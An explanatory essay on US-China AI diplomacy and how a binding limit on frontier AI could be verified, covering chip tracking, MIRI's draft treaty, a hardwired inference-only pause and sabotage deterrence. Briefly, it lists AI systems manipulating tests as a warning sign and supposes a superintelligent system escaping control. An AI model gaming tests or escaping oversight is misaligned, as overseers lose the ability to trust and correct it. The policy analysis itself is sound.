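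The leaders made the unwritten promise about military AI at their own meeting. Bessent said it meant that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, which goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account mentions only keeping AI under human control and names no limit on military systems.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander must approve each strike or could approve a whole operation once. If one approval were enough, a person could authorise an operation in the morning and leave a machine to choose targets all day. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there were clear limits. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points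 out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise.

Trump went further on 20 November, saying he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A fourth meeting was due in Miami in mid-December. Until the two governments put something in writing, the guardrails are best treated as an intention to talk.

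| Agreement | Parties | Highest level promised | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | Shared science | No |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Work towards common standards | No |
| Network of institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at launch, without China | Shared science | No |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | EU, US, UK, Canada, Japan and others have signed | Common standards for using AI | On those that ratify |
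| US–China nuclear understanding, 2024 | US and China | Outside the scale: a limit on use | No |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | Talking | No |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | All UN members may take part | Shared science | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Over 80 countries and organisations, with the US and China | Shared science | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | US and China | Incident warnings | No |

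### Why neither side has accepted limits

The Trump administration's stated reason is that limits would hold America back. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes Trump as saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In a speech in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management, and said he would not allow "any form of globalist regulation". The next day, he announced the joint guardrails. Rejecting such regulation and agreeing to guardrails are compatible if he objects mainly to rules made by international bodies, and less to a deal he negotiates himself.

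Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a good reason not to slow down alone, but a weaker reason to refuse a mutual freeze, which would keep the United States ahead for as long as both sides complied. To oppose a freeze on these grounds, one must also believe that China would cheat or that America ought to get further ahead.

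China talks much more favourably about global rules, but it hasn't offered to stop developing AI at any level of capability. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 objects to using technological monopolies and export restrictions to hold other countries back. In July 2026 Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". A country that is behind has reason to dislike a freeze, which would make the gap permanent. Moscow had a similar reason to reject the Baruch Plan in 1946.

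American chip policy makes this objection more persuasive in Beijing. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said competition had nothing to do with the military promise. He may be right, because that promise does not set either side back in the race. A limit on development would be harder to separate from the argument over chips, because chips largely determine which side would be ahead without the limit.

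Observers also disagree about what American confidence leads to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead made him freer to approve talks. But Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. If he is right about Trump, a shrinking lead could make even talks harder.

### Demands for more

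On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on AI. The Council can bind every state without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. In 2004 it required all states to adopt laws to keep terrorists and other private groups from getting weapons of mass destruction. It could in principle do the same for the most dangerous AI models. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council can make limits binding worldwide only if both countries agree to them.

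Leaders at that month's UN meetings also called for an international AI agency. OpenAI's leaders had already written in May 2023 that the most capable projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. It is hard to tell from an agency's name where it falls on the scale, however. The IAEA opened in 1957 but had no general ban on new nuclear powers to check until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years later. An AI agency without an agreed limit might produce useful standards without affecting the race.

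Other proposals are designed to start without the great powers' consent. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Amadori and colleagues propose that countries outside the two superpowers form a coalition against superintelligence and put economic pressure on any country that keeps developing it. The middle powers control large markets and parts of the chip supply chain.

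A large coalition could get AI companies to obey a limit that they would not obey for the EU alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that obeying would cost a company 30% of its revenue because less restricted rivals would take its customers. If the EU accounts for 20% of its revenue, the company would lose less by leaving the EU market than by obeying. If the EU, Japan, India, Britain and others acted together and accounted for 45%, it would lose less by obeying. The cost of obeying would also fall, since any rival that wanted to sell in those markets would face the same limit.

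The plan has at least two serious weaknesses. Like the EU's rules, it provides little leverage over Chinese developers that release their model weights for free. The American government could also retaliate, as Trump threatened to do in August 2025 with tariffs on countries that regulate American technology companies. Middle powers that depend on the United States for defence would have to believe that a superintelligence race is more dangerous than a dispute with the American government, and few of their governments have said that it is.

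In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Campaigners behind another appeal, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

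Calls to ban superintelligence have reached Congress, and some of the concern now comes from inside the industry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. Wang himself asked researchers to leave their "default path", a much vaguer request. An American ban would need a president willing to sign it, and it would bind only the United States unless other countries followed.

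### Whether this is a failure

Governments have taken some steps together on advanced AI, and they have succeeded at talking to each other. The United States and China have kept attending the same summits despite trade disputes and a change of American president. These two countries, which matter most, have also promised to warn each other about incidents. Shared scientific work has produced results, though China is not in the network of institutes and the United States supports the work less than it did.

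Governments have no agreement at all on limiting AI development or on owning advanced AI jointly. Calling this a failure is slightly misleading, because it suggests that they tried. In 1946, governments spent months debating a detailed plan for international control of atomic energy, and they voted on it. By contrast, the United States and China have never publicly negotiated a limit on AI development, so nobody knows what terms either would accept.

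The nuclear record also suggests that such agreements take time. The table measures time from the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 and from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Nuclear agreement | Years after Hiroshima | Nearest AI equivalent | Years after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| International agency, 1957 | 12 | None | – |
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | 18 | US–China incident channel, agreed in 2026 | 4 |
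| Ban on most nuclear tests, 1963 | 18 | None | – |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 | None | – |
| First US–Soviet limits on missiles, 1972 | 27 | None | – |

By this count, AI diplomacy has moved much faster than nuclear diplomacy did. The comparison is a little generous to AI diplomacy, since the nuclear hotline was in use within months of the agreement, while the AI channel still has no public rules. The starting dates are also debatable, because Hiroshima showed everyone what the weapon could do, while ChatGPT mostly showed people that a computer could help with everyday writing. The hotline agreement came only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, so governments may move quickly once they have been badly frightened.

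But the nuclear timetable is a poor standard for success. By the time of the 1963 agreements, the two superpowers had built more than 30,000 nuclear weapons and come close to using them. The world could survive slow diplomacy because the weapons did nothing until someone fired them. If a superintelligent system escaped control, there might be no second chance to contain it. If Hassabis's forecast of AGI within two to three years is roughly right, governments would have to get from an undefined warning channel to a working limit faster than they got from Bletchley to the channel.

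## Whether a binding agreement could be verified

A working limit on AI would have to bind two governments that expect each other to cheat. To verify it, inspectors would need to find any violation big enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond. Many people think a limit is impossible because governments won't stop if they can't check whether a rival has stopped. That overstates the difficulty of checking, because inspectors don't need to see everything.

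### What inspectors could and couldn't see

Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of equipment. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, at a site larger than Central Park. Researchers often count chips in equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. With its share of cooling and other equipment, an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, slightly more than an average American home, so 100,000 of them use as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and electricity suppliers know where the power goes. Buying the chips also leaves a record, since a business that spends $10 million on computers will normally report the purchase to reduce its taxes.

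Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference (running a finished model) does, so inspectors could require slow cables between chips meant only for inference. They could also require operators to record the code and data for each training run, and could check those records by rerunning some of the work.

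Ruling out a training run hidden among legitimate work is harder. Under the standards in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, inspectors could be confident only if they accounted for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory, wiped the memory every few minutes so that a hidden run kept losing its progress, or recomputed enough outputs to leave almost no room for hidden data. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards.

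New algorithms are even harder to detect, because a better training method can begin as an idea in someone's head. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers catching banned research by screening what people ask AI systems to do. But this works only on chips that inspectors already monitor. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly every cluster that could run one.

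A limit can therefore work for large training runs but not for small ones. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces the research paper *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a training run size below which governments can no longer enforce it. Whether an agreement could last depends on where that point lies and how fast it moves.

### Controlling the supply of chips

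Only a few companies can make the best AI chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint, and its mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory they need. Anyone breaking the agreement would also struggle to build new factories quickly. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) says that adding capacity takes years, even for companies with every reason to hurry.

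ASML's chipmaking machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan. *Building the Pause Button*, from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, says that in some ways the pause button already exists. Switching off the machines would stop the production of new chips, but the millions of chips already installed would keep working.

American export controls give some idea of how well a government can control this supply. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies still built several large clusters with smuggled Nvidia chips, as Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports. Others rented chips in foreign data centres, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that these supplied two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia became some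 of the world's largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies.

The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips going to those four countries and Brazil, and limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent. ChinaTalk points out that these companies might rent near Washington instead, because the rule doesn't apply inside the United States. An inspector who counted only the chips inside China would miss this rented capacity.

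The controls have still made a difference. A Shanghai investor quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* described the latest measures, together with efforts to prevent distillation, as a short-term "total lockdown". But the controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, according to Hindustan Times' sources. If that works, controlling ASML's best machines won't be enough, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* quotes a Chinese analyst who still considers advanced lithography a bottleneck, so there is probably some time left.

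Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty. The Chinese government never agreed to the American controls and has no reason to enforce them, whereas under a treaty it would have promised to help count the chips. If the government itself cheated, though, the smuggling record would be very relevant.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. Four of its researchers have written a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

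The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Many existing models already exceed the 10^24 limit, so further training of a model that predates the agreement is capped separately at 10^23 operations.

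Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because that many chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above this limit. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members.

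Suppose a member state hides a cluster. The table extends their calculation to larger numbers of chips and gives their view of how easily others could find the chips. Fithian says Astra took something like 10^27 operations or more.

| Hidden H100s | Could others find them? | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
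| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 4 months |

A state with 1,000 hidden chips could train a model over the limit in less than two weeks, perhaps without anyone noticing, but the model would be far weaker than those that already exist. To match Astra within a few months, the state would have to hide about 100,000 chips, which would be very hard. Because the limit is low, a state would have to exceed it by a wide margin before doing something dangerous.

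The margin shrinks as training methods improve, so the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and reward whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. It is still the weakest part of their plan, because a government that wanted to cheat could put a few dozen of those people to work in secret.

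A state might hide its chips in a military data centre, because the draft allows less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites. Other members could demand a surprise inspection, but under the draft an executive council of the United States and China would have to approve it by consensus. Negotiators would have to make sure that neither country could block an inspection of itself.

Scher and colleagues also judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence just by running. That judgement looks less secure now that companies hand a growing share of AI research to their models. If existing models can invent better training methods, inspectors need to know how people are using them, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. *AI Breakout Time* argues for low limits on related grounds. Each new model speeds up work on its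 successor, so anyone who breaks a pause set at a higher level of capability has less work left to do.

### The hardwired pause

Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making chips that can train models, and would then track those chips. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that factories stop making such chips. Under this "hardwired pause", factories would switch to inference-only chips, which run approved models quickly but are impractical for training new frontier models. Governments would retire the older chips as the new ones became plentiful. Companies could keep selling AI to the people who use it.

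In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, three members of the group, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, say the pause could last a decade or more. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is doing so. Scientists could also use training-capable chips openly at a few internationally governed sites.

One kind of inference-only chip has a finished model built into its circuits. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one from the start-up Taalas that permanently contains a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B. Taalas claims the chip is many times faster than an ordinary Nvidia chip. The model has 8 billion parameters and the largest models have more than a trillion, so Taalas is a long way from hardwiring a frontier model. The chip also has room for small add-ons that adjust the model, so the model isn't completely fixed.

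The design matters because much of reinforcement learning consists of running a model on tasks and then adjusting it. If an inference chip could load any model, a cheat could do most of the work on legal chips and would need only a few hidden training chips for the adjustments. A chip with a fixed model would be much less useful for this, because it couldn't run the adjusted model.

Under the hardwired pause, unlike under MIRI's draft, a state that hid a cluster of old chips couldn't divert replacements from legal production, and AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. But the first count would have to be very thorough. If the world had 20 million training-capable chips, a census that found 99% of them would miss 200,000, about twice as many as Astra needed. Most of the missed chips would probably be scattered among many owners, unless a government had hidden them deliberately.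 Fithian says that China has less hardware than OpenAI, so 100,000 missing chips should be noticeable there.

The pause would most likely end because training methods improved. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 after four years and two after ten. If it fell 1.5-fold a year, the run would still take about 1,700 chips after ten years. The claim that the pause could last a decade therefore depends on research slowing a great deal. It might, because researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments, but existing models could still help them look for better methods.

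Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that leaders might lack the patience to keep cooperating. They also warn that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Fithian told Nautilus that the verification tools are still in development, and Holliday thought the hardest part might be political will.

### What arms inspectors found and missed

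Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. For 13 years, each could also keep inspectors outside a former missile factory in the other country to weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied.

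The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, cameras and seals. For weapon-ready plutonium, it aims to detect within a month the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. An AI agency would need a similar threshold for missing chips. Its job would be harder in one respect, because nuclear work can leave radioactive traces for inspectors to sample, but a finished computation leaves none.

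Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared work. Inspection can expose cheating, but other states still have to be able and willing to stop it. The agency's tests in North Korea in 1992 suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted, yet it eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

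The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, but Moscow didn't admit to it until 1992. This history is a strong argument against an AI treaty that relies on promises. Inspections can also be inconclusive, because the same equipment can make weapons or vaccines, much as the same chip can do training or inference. When American and British experts visited Soviet laboratories in 1991, they saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts denied any weapons work.

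Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that an AI treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty would fail, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since that treaty. It credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with preventing others from doing so. Protection surely mattered, and the treaty's supporters can't prove how many countries would have nuclear weapons without it. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four is a good result for most purposes but a failure by MIRI's standard, since Scher and colleagues think the world can't risk even one superintelligence built in violation of the rules.

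### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that an agreement needn't depend on trust or perfect verification. The United States and China could agree on a list of warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself or trying harder to manipulate tests. If these signs showed that danger was growing faster than safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified work. The chance of detecting cheating, and the consequences for the cheater, would have to be great enough to make compliance the better choice.

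How detectable is enough depends on what is at stake. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others catch it, compared with complying. It does better to comply if the chance of being caught is greater than

G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to be above 90%. Wagman's argument therefore works well when a government expects an ordinary advantage, but less well when it expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world. The argument works better if that government also fears losing control of what it builds, because it then expects a smaller gain.

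Some of Wagman's warning signs, such as a sudden increase in computing power, are fairly visible from outside a company, but others are visible only from inside. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside frontier companies, with access to the buildings and read-only access to code, messages and computing records. This would reveal much more than counting chips. But Anthropic and OpenAI already withhold some secrets from friendly evaluators, and a rival government's inspectors could learn how to catch up, so even an honest country might refuse such inspections.

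A pause could also get harder to enforce the longer it lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after two years, growth in computing power would cut this to less than six months, leaving the leader less time to find out and respond. With Gan's illustrative numbers, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, well short of the five-year pause in one plan Gan considers.

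Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause. The hardwired pause would stop the growth in training-capable chips, and MIRI's draft would allow limits on chip production, so both would slow this doubling. Better algorithms could still speed it up. The result is also a reason for governments to make monitoring cheaper before they reach an agreement. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification.

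### Sabotage instead of inspection

Some people would rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and thought it already described the great powers' situation.

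This doesn't require a treaty, but a state would still need to know what its rival is doing. AI improves gradually, so a government may not know when a rival has gone too far, whereas a missile launch is sudden and visible. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in 2025 that states would find it hard to see a rival's progress and couldn't be sure that sabotage would work. A state that hid a cluster from inspectors might well hide it from saboteurs too.

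Sabotage may also do no more than delay a determined government. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began the larger secret programme that IAEA inspectors later missed. States that feared attacks on their data centres would have the same reason to bury or disperse them, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

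Escalation is the more serious danger. A nuclear power whose largest data centre exploded might not believe that the attack was meant only to slow its AI. Even a cyberattack could be mistaken for the start of a war, and a training run that failed by accident could look like sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested reducing these risks by making clear in advance what would provoke each response, and by building data centres away from cities.

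MIRI's draft also allows members of the agreement to use force to disrupt a superintelligence project if diplomacy and sanctions failed. But they would have agreed beforehand which training runs were forbidden, and would usually have inspectors' reports before anyone considered an attack.
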